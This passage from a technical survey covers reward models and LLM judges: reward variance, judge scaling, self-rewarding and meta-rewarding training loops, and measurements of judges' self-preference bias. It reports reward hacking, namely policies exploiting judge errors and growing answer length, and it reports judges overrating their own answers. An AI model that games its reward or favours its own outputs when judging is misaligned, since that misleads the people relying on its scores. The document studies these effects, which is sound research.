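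The closest experimental test of a shared starting point comes from *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models. *RewardBench 2* used PPO to train one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 different reward models. The policy's average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before this training. Reward models from the same line of models as the policy, trained on similar prompts, mostly raised that average to around 60, although their own benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. When the reward model started from Llama Instruct, the policy often failed to improve, even if the reward model was among the most accurate.

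This result is weaker support for a shared base than it appears, because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B both descend from Llama 3.1 8B. A reward model made from the 8B Instruct version therefore had much the same pretraining knowledge as the policy and differed mainly in its later training, so missing facts are an unlikely explanation for the result. If anything, since sharing a base was not enough, the result suggests starting the reward model from the policy's own fine-tuned version.

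POLAR's results show that a shared base is not always necessary either. Its reward models came from InternLM2.5, yet the 7-billion-parameter version raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.4 to 56.3 on the 20 benchmarks and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 64.5 to 70.5. The reference answers may have made up for any mismatch between the bases.

*RewardBench 2* found that accuracy was a much better guide to a reward model's performance when the model only had to choose among finished answers than when it was used in training. The developers had a policy write 16 answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. Training evidently depends on something that accuracy does not measure.

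### Why the most accurate reward model may not teach best

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identified one such property, reward variance. It measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the answers a particular policy is likely to write. Accuracy depends only on the order of those scores. Suppose a policy gives four answers with equal probability, and two reward models, A and B, score them as follows.

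| Answer | True quality | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.7 |
| Fourth | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.0 |

A ranks all six pairs of answers correctly. B swaps the second and third answers, so it ranks five of the six pairs correctly. Both sets of scores average 0.5. If the training algorithm subtracts that average from each score, the best answer is left with +0.02 from A and +0.5 from B. For a policy with one adjustable number per answer, the first small update raises the expected true quality about 21 times as fast with B as with A, despite B's mistake.

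The outcome of this example depends on the algorithm. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would stretch A's scores to about the same spread as B's and put A slightly ahead. Razin and colleagues mostly used a method without that step, but they put all the reward models on the same overall scale before comparing them. In their experiments, low variance therefore means that a reward model's scores for this policy's answers cover little of the model's range. They also proved a lower limit on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount. The limit is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance a thousandfold makes the limit ten times longer.

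In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a policy based on the open model Pythia-2.8B and treated a high-quality reward model as the ground truth. They also built an artificial scorer that ranked every pair exactly as the ground truth did but gave scores that were closer together, and so had lower variance. This perfectly accurate scorer improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. Early in training, an ordinary reward model worked better than the ground-truth scores, but its advantage disappeared with longer training because the policy began to exploit the reward model's errors. Variance and accuracy combined best predicted true improvement after one pass through the data, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.83 for variance alone.

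The same reward model can also suit one policy and not another. For example, if a reward model gives 1 to proofs by induction and 0 to everything else, a policy that sometimes writes such proofs learns from it quickly, while a policy that never does always gets 0 and learns nothing. In experiments with four public reward models and several Pythia and Llama policies, the reward model that produced the largest true improvement varied from policy to policy. The scores from one of the four, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its scores the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest true gains.

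The best argument for retraining a judge as the policy changes comes from an experiment by Razin and colleagues. They built five reward models from the same starting policy and varied the share of training pairs that contained the policy's own answers. With none, the reward variance was 0.31 and the model ranked 58.7% of the policy's answer pairs correctly. When all the pairs came from the policy, the variance doubled to 0.63 and accuracy rose to 66.0%. Accuracy on other models' answers fell from 76.2% to 63.0%, but a mixture with 75% of the policy's own answers kept most of both benefits.

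All five reward models started from the same point, so the differences in their results came from the training data. A team could retrain a downloaded judge from another family on its policy's answers in the same way. It would also need fresh labels for those answers each time. In this experiment, the labels came from the simulated ground truth.

### Larger judges and longer training

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, measured the effect of using larger and better-trained judges. They studied story writing, where no program can check the answer, and used Alibaba's Qwen3 models in every role. Their reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter (32B) model that they fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the winner. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

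The researchers froze this judge and had it label about 22,000 pairs of stories. They then trained smaller judges, from 0.6B to 14B, to reproduce its choices. The answer-only judges learned by imitating the correct verdict, and the thinking judges through GRPO, with a reward for reaching it. The researchers used each smaller judge to train a policy with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of answers. The judge compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped pairs whose two verdicts cancelled out.

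Training greatly improved the judges. A 4B thinking judge agreed with the reference judge on 60.0% of pairs before training and 83.2% after GRPO. When fine-tuned on reasoning written by a 32B model, it reached only 64.7%. At every size, trained thinking judges were more accurate than trained answer-only judges.

To see whether the policies also improved, Raychev and colleagues had the reference judge compare the policies' stories and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss. With a 4B answer-only judge, a 4B policy peaked at 961 if the judge had been trained and at 476 if it had not. With thinking judges, the corresponding peaks were 803 and 542.

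The policy with the trained thinking judge then got worse. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 501, while the rating from its own judge kept rising. At step 460 it was behind the policy with the untrained thinking judge, which was rated 542. This reversal is less certain than the decline, because at step 450 the trained judge's policy was ahead by 577 to 414.

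The more accurate type of judge usually produced worse policies. In eight comparisons with matching model sizes, the answer-only judge produced the higher peak seven times. Training a judge for too long could also make the resulting policy worse. A thinking judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%.

Judges larger than the policy brought further gains. Raychev and colleagues rated all the matched configurations together on a separate scale, so the scores here are not comparable with the 961 above. A 4B policy peaked at 1488 with a 4B answer-only judge, 1549 with an 8B judge and 1719 with a 14B judge. Among thinking judges, the 8B model did slightly better than the 14B, with 1507 against 1451. A team that gives its judge the same base as its policy may therefore lose quality. But it could instead spend the extra compute on a larger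 policy, since an 8B policy with a 4B answer-only judge peaked at 1736.

All these policy results rely on one learned judge and cover one kind of writing. The reference judge is an answer-only Qwen3 model, so the smaller answer-only judges may have done well partly because they shared its preferences. When a different Qwen3 model compared stories from the two kinds of training, it chose the answer-only story in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to even. No people rated the policies' stories. In one configuration, 94% of the stories the answer-only policy wrote at its peak began with the same line, so a high rating did not mean varied writing. Every model came from one family, so the experiment cannot show whether a judge from another base would have produced a better policy.

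### A frozen copy as the judge

*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) skipped judge training and used a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to judge a policy that started from the same weights. The medical and scientific questions came with lists of grading criteria. The frozen copy answered "true" or "false" for each criterion, and the criteria it marked as met determined the reward.

The method also uses the judge's internal calculations to decide which parts of an answer earned the reward. For token $t$, with embedding $e_t$ (the list of numbers that represents it inside the judge), it computes

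$$b_t = e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} \log p_{\text{judge}}(z), \qquad r_t = \frac{\exp(b_t/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(b_k/\tau)}\, r$$

Here $z$ is the verdict, $r$ is the reward for the whole answer and $\tau$ controls how unevenly the method divides that reward among tokens. The number $b_t$ estimates how much token $t$ contributed to the verdict, and $r_t$ is that token's share of the reward. The calculation requires the judge's weights, so it would not work through a closed judge's ordinary service. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the policy scored 44.5 with this method and 39.5 with standard GRPO, which credits every token equally.

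Zhang and colleagues then kept the 1.5B policy and replaced its frozen copy with larger judges. A separate Qwen3 model graded the final answers.

| Test | Before training | Judge: frozen copy, 1.5B | Judge: Qwen2.5, 7B | Judge: Llama 3.1, 8B | Judge: Qwen3, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical) | 32.2 | 44.5 | 45.3 | 43.7 | 45.9 |
| RaR-Medicine (medical) | 27.7 | 35.5 | 36.6 | 34.5 | 36.3 |
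| ResearchQA (academic) | 41.2 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 56.8 | 55.4 |
| RaR-Science (academic) | 36.2 | 43.3 | 43.1 | 43.6 | 43.5 |

No larger judge beat the frozen copy by more than 1.8 points on any test, although the largest had 20 times as many parameters. The criteria probably explain why size mattered much less here than in story writing. Deciding whether an answer tells a patient to call an ambulance takes less skill than deciding which of two stories is better. Whoever wrote the criteria had supplied much of the expertise, and the final grader used criteria of the same kind.

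A frozen copy without such criteria achieved much less as a baseline in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026). Qwen3.5-9B judged answers from a policy that started as the same model, with no correct answers available during training. Averaged over three runs, the policy improved by 2.1 points at explaining people's intentions in videos, 2.5 at recognizing sentiment and 2.0 at respecting preferences a user had expressed earlier. It lost 2.7 points at recognizing humor, falling from 63.1 to 60.4.

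Ong and colleagues got far more from the same frozen model by changing what they asked it to do. For each pair of answers, the model proposes observations that would favor one over the other, such as a tone of voice that contradicts the speaker's words. It then checks whether each observation is present, and the method adds up the results. With these rewards, the policy's humor score rose to 69.5 and its preference score rose from 44.7 to 75.4. On sentiment, the verdict was right 54% of the time with one check and 69% with twelve, so the frozen model could recognize more than a single check revealed.

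## Training a model on its own scores, round by round

A frozen copy of the policy doesn't get better at judging as the policy improves. *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, published in January 2024 by researchers at Meta and New York University, introduced a method that replaces the judge after every round. The model scores its own answers, trains on those scores, and then scores a new batch with its updated weights. The researchers hoped that a model that got better at following instructions would also get better at judging, since a request to grade an answer is itself an instruction.

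### The original loop

The researchers began with the base version of Llama 2 70B and used human data to teach it to answer prompts and to judge answers. For answering, they fine-tuned it on 3,200 examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. Open Assistant has no written grades to teach judging, so they had a fine-tuned version of the model write a justification and a score out of 5 for answers in the collection. They kept the grades that put the answers in the same order as the human rankings, which left 1,630 training examples. Fine-tuning on both sets produced a model called M1.

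In each round of self-training, a separate model writes new prompts, and M1 writes four answers to each. Because its scores vary between attempts, M1 grades every answer three times, and the average becomes the answer's score. Under the grading prompt, an answer can earn up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.

Suppose the prompt is "How do I keep a basil plant alive indoors?" and M1 gives these invented scores:

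| Answer | Three self-scores | Average | Role in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 | None |
| B | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 | Winner |
| C | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 | Loser |
| D | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | None |

DPO then makes B more likely relative to C. It uses only which answer scored higher, so a gap of 0.33 points would count as much as this gap of 2. If the highest and lowest average scores were equal, the researchers would discard the pair. Nobody checks B against an outside source, so if B is well organized but wrong about watering, training still reinforces it.

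M1 produced 3,964 pairs in this way, and training on them turned it into M2. M2 then produced 6,942 pairs, and training on those turned it into M3. The model trained on its own scores for only two rounds, because the first of the paper's three iterations is the fine-tuning on human data.

### Results on Llama 2 70B

| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2) | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
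| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench: mathematics, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other categories (out of 10) | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Natural Questions, factual recall | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the answers, and GPT-4, which judged the comparisons, tends to favor long answers. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and they too preferred the later models by growing margins. That makes it less likely that the improvement only reflected GPT-4's particular preferences, although people can also favor long answers.

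Most of the improvement in judging came from human data. A version of the model trained without the judging examples agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. Training on those examples added 13.6 percentage points, and the two rounds of self-training added 3.0 more. The test used answers from Open Assistant, so it does not measure how well M3 ranked its own answers, which the loop depends on.

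The model's math scores rose slightly when GPT-4 did the grading but fell slightly on GSM8K, where a program can check the answers. The researchers suggested that the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge better. They also noted that the Open Assistant prompts contain little reasoning.

The model itself only wrote the answers and scored them. The new prompts came from Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had trained from the same base with a large amount of human feedback, though in a further experiment the trained model could write them too. GPT-4 graded most of the results. Claude 2 labeled no training pairs, but it compared versions of the model saved every 200 training steps, and the researchers used its judgments to decide when to stop training and so which version went into the next round.

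The wording of the grading prompt also mattered. When the researchers described the 5-point scale as quality levels instead of points to add up, the untrained judge's agreement with people fell from 65.1% to 26.6%. Choosing between two answers at random would do better, so the judge was probably giving many answers the same score.

### Judging the judgments

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the original loop trains the model on better and worse answers but never on better and worse judgments, so its judging can improve only as a side effect. They added a step in which the model also compares its own judgments.

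For each prompt, the model writes seven answers and grades each one 11 times. The researchers use the answer whose grades vary most to train the model as a judge. The model compares its judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders, and decides which one applied the grading criteria more accurately. The researchers convert these results into Elo ratings and use the best and worst judgments as a preference pair. They then use DPO to train the model on pairs of judgments and pairs of answers together.

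Wu and colleagues also changed how the loop picks answers, to stop answers from getting longer. Suppose the scores for one prompt range from 2 to 5, and the researchers treat scores in the top tenth of that range as tied for best and scores in the bottom tenth as tied for worst. The winner is then the shortest answer that scores at least 4.7, and the loser is the longest answer that scores 2.3 or less.

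Four rounds of training raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9% to 39.4%. Length control corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Ordinary self-rewarding with the same length rule reached 35.5%, so judge training appears to have added about 4 points.

Other measurements make that advantage less certain. After three rounds, the two methods were 0.6 points apart. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, the final scores were 29.1% and 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. When each final model picked the best and worst of seven answers, GPT-4 agreed with the two models' choices almost equally often (64.5% and 64.4%).

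When comparing judgments, the model also developed a bias toward the one with the higher score, preferring it 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on those preferences raised the judge's average score from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left less room to distinguish a good answer from a better one. The model also increasingly preferred whichever judgment it read first. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds and trained only the model's answers in the last two.

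### Two reward models in one network

After a round of DPO, researchers can get a model's ranking of two answers in two ways. They can ask it to write a judgment, or they can calculate the reward that DPO defines from the model's own probabilities. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, repeated the original method on Mistral 7B and found that the two rankings disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in every round, about as often as two random rankings would.

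The disagreement was just as common on pairs the model had recently trained on. For those pairs, the DPO reward closely follows the previous round's labels, so the updated judge was rejecting about half of its predecessor's choices. It is unlikely that the judge had improved and was correcting old mistakes, because on RewardBench it picked the better answer only about 50% of the time with Mistral 7B and 60% with the instruction-tuned version.

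Training on such labels helped little. Three rounds raised the instruction-tuned model's ordinary win rate from 16.1% to 28.4%, but its average answer grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round, then fell to 24.0% by the third. Mistral 7B has a tenth as many parameters as the model in the original experiment, and a judge this weak provides little useful training signal.

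To fix this, Zhou and colleagues train the two rankings to agree. When one ranks a pair with high confidence, a penalty pulls the other towards it, and DPO uses only the pairs on which both have the same winner. The method also runs the judge on each pair in both orders, with two versions of the grading prompt, and averages the four results. Over three rounds, the length-controlled win rate of Mistral 7B rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, while training with a separate, widely used reward model raised it to only 15.9%. GSM8K accuracy hardly changed (36.6% before and 36.5% after).

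On RewardBench, the choices that the two rankings shared were more accurate than either ranking on its own, so agreement helped filter out bad labels. Two rankings can still agree and both be wrong, especially after a penalty has made them more similar.

### Scoring mathematics one step at a time

A long mathematics solution is hard to sum up in a score out of 5. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o's agreement rate with human assessments was 0.32 when it scored whole solutions and 0.88 when it compared two possible next steps.

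Their method therefore has the model judge its own work one step at a time. The model writes six candidates for the next step, compares each with the others, and adds the one with the most wins to the solution. It repeats this until it reaches an answer. DPO later trains the model to prefer the candidate with the most wins at each step to the one with the fewest.

The researchers applied three rounds of this method to two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 51.3% to 55.7% for the 7B model and from 55.9% to 60.6% for the 72B model. With ordinary self-rewarding, the 7B model gained 1.2 points and the 72B model lost 1.3.

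About four-fifths of the 72B model's average gain comes from eight more correct answers on two small competition tests, which have 30 and 40 questions. On MATH, a much larger test, the model improved by only 1.0 point. The 7B result is more convincing because that model gained 3.8 points on MATH.

To get started, the method also relied on OpenAI's closed model o1, which split 28,889 worked solutions into steps and wrote the example judgments. The researchers selected those examples with a reward model they had trained on PRM800K, a collection of human labels for individual steps. This preparation raised the 7B model's accuracy as a judge from 57.2% to 92.8%. The three rounds of self-training then improved the policy but left the model's accuracy as a judge about the same, at 92.2%.

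When the training problems have known answers, researchers can drop the self-judge. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) repeats the cycle of sampling answers, forming pairs and running DPO, but it chooses the winners by comparing final answers with the known correct answers.

### Learning to judge from an outside check

Correct labels can also train the judge. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) taught models to follow each answer with a short assessment and a verdict, such as "Correct" or "Incorrect". An outside judge or a program rewards the answers and supplies the labels that train the verdicts, so the model's own verdicts never serve as rewards or labels.

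In the safety experiments, a separate 8-billion-parameter judge assessed what a 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote, and the smaller model learned to imitate the judge's reasoning. But as the smaller model's writing became safer, almost all the examples were labeled "Safe", and the model began to give that verdict nearly every time. On a test set that was half unsafe, it labeled fewer than 10% of the texts "Unsafe". The researchers fixed this by training the model's verdicts only on pairs with one safe and one unsafe text, which raised accuracy to about 86%.

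With this balanced training, the model's writing was safe 94.6% of the time on average over five tests, compared with 91.1% for a model trained with safety rewards that had not learned to give verdicts. When the model with balanced training wrote eight continuations and used its own verdicts to choose one, the rate rose to 98.2%. OpenAI's much larger open model gpt-oss-120b did the final grading.

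For mathematics, Tan and colleagues eventually replaced the outside judge with a program that checks answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model writes eight solutions to each problem, and the method picks one correct and one incorrect solution. The model then writes four assessments of each. An assessment scores 1 if its verdict is right, 0 if it is wrong and −0.1 if it contains no clear verdict. If all eight solutions are correct, or all eight are wrong, the problem isn't used to train the model's judging.

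The researchers then tested how useful the verdicts were for choosing among eight answers.

| Test | Average answer | Answer with the best verdicts | Most common answer | Vote weighted by verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 52.3% | 60.9% | 63.1% | 65.3% |
| GSM8K | 82.9% | 87.2% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| AMC23 | 24.4% | 30.8% | 28.2% | 30.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.2% | 29.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 34.0% | 36.0% | 39.1% | 40.1% |

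Choosing the answer with the best verdicts was better than choosing at random, but on four of the five tests it was worse than taking the most common answer. Combining the two methods worked at least as well as either one alone on every test.

The model was also much better at catching its own errors on some tests than on others. It caught 80.6% of its wrong solutions on OlympiadBench but only 45.3% on GSM8K, where it usually approved whatever it had written. Its training in checking mathematics did not carry over to the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, where its verdicts were right 51.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. It often guessed an option itself and then rejected any solution that chose a different one.

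Tan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to state its confidence as a number $c$ between 0 and 1. The reward was $1-(c-r)^2$, where $r$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. A confidence of 0.9 in a wrong solution earns 0.19, while 0.2 earns 0.96. After this training, the model gave a correct solution higher confidence than a wrong one about 84% of the time. A model trained only to solve problems and then prompted for its confidence did so 61% of the time.

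### How many rounds help

In most experiments, the largest gains come in the first two or three rounds. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after each round. The Llama results come from Wu and colleagues and the Mistral results from Zhou and colleagues. The last row, from *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), shows repeated rounds of ordinary DPO for comparison.

| Method and model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
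|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding with length rule, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Meta-Rewarding, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
| Self-rewarding, Mistral 7B | 10.7 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 10.7 | – |
| Self-rewarding, Mistral 7B Instruct | 23.5 | 26.7 | 24.8 | 24.0 | – |
| Consistency training, Mistral 7B | 10.8 | 14.5 | 18.5 | 24.9 | – |
| Consistency training, Mistral 7B Instruct | 22.1 | 28.8 | 34.8 | 35.0 | – |
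| Repeated DPO | 33.4 | 40.0 | 42.2 | 42.4 | – |

The Llama rows start at 25.5% because the researchers had already fine-tuned the model on the judging examples. Two of the methods were still improving at a good pace when their experiments ended, so these results do not establish a fixed limit.

Gains also slowed or reversed in other experiments. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) ran three rounds with the DPO reward as the judge and three with written judgments, and both versions got worse in the third. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), a judge of answers about images improved by about 10% in its first round and about 3% in each later one. *ImProver 2* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite mathematical proofs, found that performance peaked in the second or third round, depending on the measure.

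A model can still get worse in later rounds when its answers are checked against the ground truth instead of by a self-judge. *Better, Faster* (2026) ran five rounds of two older methods that fine-tune a model on its own correct answers. Accuracy on medical questions rose and then declined, possibly because the model trained too heavily on easy questions. A version that collected more of the difficult ones kept improving, though by less each round.

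Reusing the same prompts is one likely cause of the slowdown. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) explains that as a model improves, it solves more problems on every attempt, while it still fails every attempt on the hardest ones. Neither kind of problem yields both a correct and an incorrect answer to compare. When the researchers used new problems in each round, the gains continued.

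Longer answers could also eventually stop progress, according to *AIPO* (2024), which found that additional rounds improved performance but amplified the growth in length. In an extreme case from *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), three rounds without a length penalty produced answers about three times as long as GPT-4's, and the length-controlled win rate was only 12%.

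The contrast between winning and losing answers may also shrink as a model's worst answers improve. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses this by taking the losing answers from an earlier version of the model and the winning answers from a later one.

A more basic limit is that a model's judgments come from the same weights as its answers. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues from information theory that a closed loop cannot add information. Self-training can still help a model give its better answers more often, but that benefit runs out. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a simple version in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it, so training makes likely answers even more likely. A written judgment can depart from those probabilities, so the analysis only partly applies to the methods above. *When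 Updating Stops Being Learning* reports that, as of September 2026, researchers had no single explanation for why these loops deteriorate.

No fixed number of rounds is safe, so a team needs a way to tell when to stop. The model's own scores are a poor guide because they can keep rising when accuracy does not. Tan and colleagues could use the answer-checking program instead. Late in their mathematics run, the average reward for correct solutions fell from 0.16 to 0.09, so they went back to an earlier version of the model.

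## Why models favour their own answers, and how this is measured

When a policy grades its own answers, it may rate them too highly because they are its own or because they resemble what it would write. Researchers call this self-preference. A strong model should often choose its own answers over those of weaker models, so doing so often isn't enough to show bias. Researchers test for bias by comparing the judge's ratings with other ratings of the same answers.

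### Earned and unearned wins

For an answer $y$ from the judge's own model, self-preference is

$$b(y) = s_{\text{judge}}(y) - s_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The judge gives an answer $y$ the rating $s_{\text{judge}}(y)$, and $s_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the rating from other judges, from people or from a check against the ground truth. Some judges overrate every model's answers, so researchers compare the gap between the two ratings on the judge's own answers with the gap on other models' answers, or they use rankings, which don't change if a judge overrates every model equally.

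Suppose a judge compares its own model's answers with another model's on ten arithmetic questions, and exactly one of the two answers to each question is right. If its own model is right on nine questions and the judge always picks the right answer, it picks its own model 90% of the time. If its own model is right on only five but the judge still picks it on nine, the rate is again 90%, but four of those nine choices are wrong, so self-preference is 40 percentage points. Those four mistakes might still only show that the judge is bad at arithmetic, unless it makes fewer of them when another model wrote the wrong answer.

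In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show how misleading the obvious comparison can be. They chose one judge from each of four open-model families and had each judge compare answers from all four families, but never its own text. The table gives the share of comparisons each family's answers won, counting a tie as half a win.

| Family | Wins from its own family's judge | Average wins that judge gave the other families | Average wins from the other three judges |
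|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% |

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 16 points more support than other families' answers, while the Yi judge treated all the families about equally. But the full panel rated Qwen's answers the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When Awuni and colleagues compared different judges on the same answers, Qwen and Yi both favored their own family by 7.6 points. Across the four families, the bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. The bias did not shrink when they accounted for two human experts' preferences, although the experts agreed with each other on only two-thirds of the items they labeled.

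### Measurements on recent models

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. The answers appeared in random order, without the models' names. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did.

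An answer in position $r$ of eight beats $8-r$ of its seven rivals, so we can convert the positions Ansari and colleagues report into win rates and see how much of each judge's self-win rate the other judges' rankings would support.

| Judge | Win rate of its answers in its own rankings | Win rate of the same answers in the others' rankings | Gap in positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 48% | 2.94 |
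| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 62% | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74% | 56% | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99% | 86% | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30% | 20% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 47% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 51% | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 19% | 14% | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answers first. Most of this self-win rate was justified, because the other judges also ranked its answers best. GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower self-win rate, but the other judges' rankings justified only about half of it. The Qwen judges usually ranked their own answers near the bottom, but still higher than the other judges ranked them.

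These gaps slightly overstate the bias. When a judge moves its own answer up, it pushes the other seven down, which lowers the reference rankings used to measure the other judges' bias. If all eight judges had the same bias, an observed gap of 1.22 would correspond to a real shift of about 1.07 positions. The result shows that judges rank their own answers higher than the other judges do. It doesn't establish which ranking a doctor would endorse, because Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review.

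The bias was about the same (1.26 positions) when the judges ranked answers without any grading criteria. In simulated consultations with patients, it was roughly half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

Other methods give more mixed results. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used only pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a 10-point scale. It measured how often each of 20 models chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the model chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own. Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307.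 Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229.

This baseline corrects for how decisive a judge is, but probably not for all its preferences. A judge that scores detailed answers higher and also writes detailed answers would still appear to favour its own.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests whether judges favour their own answers when grading with a list of yes-or-no criteria, which might seem to leave less room for bias. It uses criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer contains no commas or whether code passes a test. The paper measures the share of failed criteria that each judge wrongly marks as met in its own answers, then divides it by the same share for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

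For instructions such as avoiding commas, the 12 judges' ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1. For code, most judges had a ratio significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. That figure overstates the problem, because GPT-5 judged 97% of the code criteria correctly and made few false approvals of any kind. The mistakes in GPT-5's own code may also be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only code of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups and zero in the easiest.

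On HealthBench, where the criteria are more subjective, GPT-5's scores for its own answers included a relative bonus of more than 4 points out of 100. The smallest Gemma model's bonus was almost 11 points. Both Llama models were less likely to overrate their own answers than those of unrelated models.

The same model can appear biased on one task and not on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured other models in Yang and colleagues' test, but on a coding task it was 1.78 times as likely to approve its own failing code as an unrelated model's. On HealthBench its ratio was 0.93, not clearly different from 1. A team planning to use self-judging would need to measure the bias on its own kind of task.

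### How much of the bias is uncertainty

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested judges on tasks with known answers and found that strong models chose their own answers more often mainly because those answers were right more often. Harmful self-preference, the paper's term for a judge choosing its own wrong answer, persisted most on questions where the judge did badly.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of this harmful self-preference is unrelated to who wrote the answer. A judge that cannot solve a problem may be guessing when it compares two solutions. If so, it would choose its own wrong answer half the time, and earlier studies would count each of those votes as bias.

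To separate guessing from favoritism, Roytburg and colleagues kept the question and the opposing answer but replaced the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model. They then subtracted the judge's support for the substitute from its support for its own answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 35.5%, of which 0.3 percentage points remained after the subtraction. For Qwen2.5-72B, 19.3 of 62.0 points remained.

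Over 37,448 comparisons, covering reruns of four earlier studies, uncertainty explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The best-known of the four, by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng in 2024, had found that language models could recognize their own news summaries and favoured them. In the rerun, GPT-4 supported other models' inferior summaries more than its own inferior ones, by about 18 points on one news collection and 23 on another. However, the method only required GPT-5 to judge both summaries worse than the same third one, so they may not have been equally bad.

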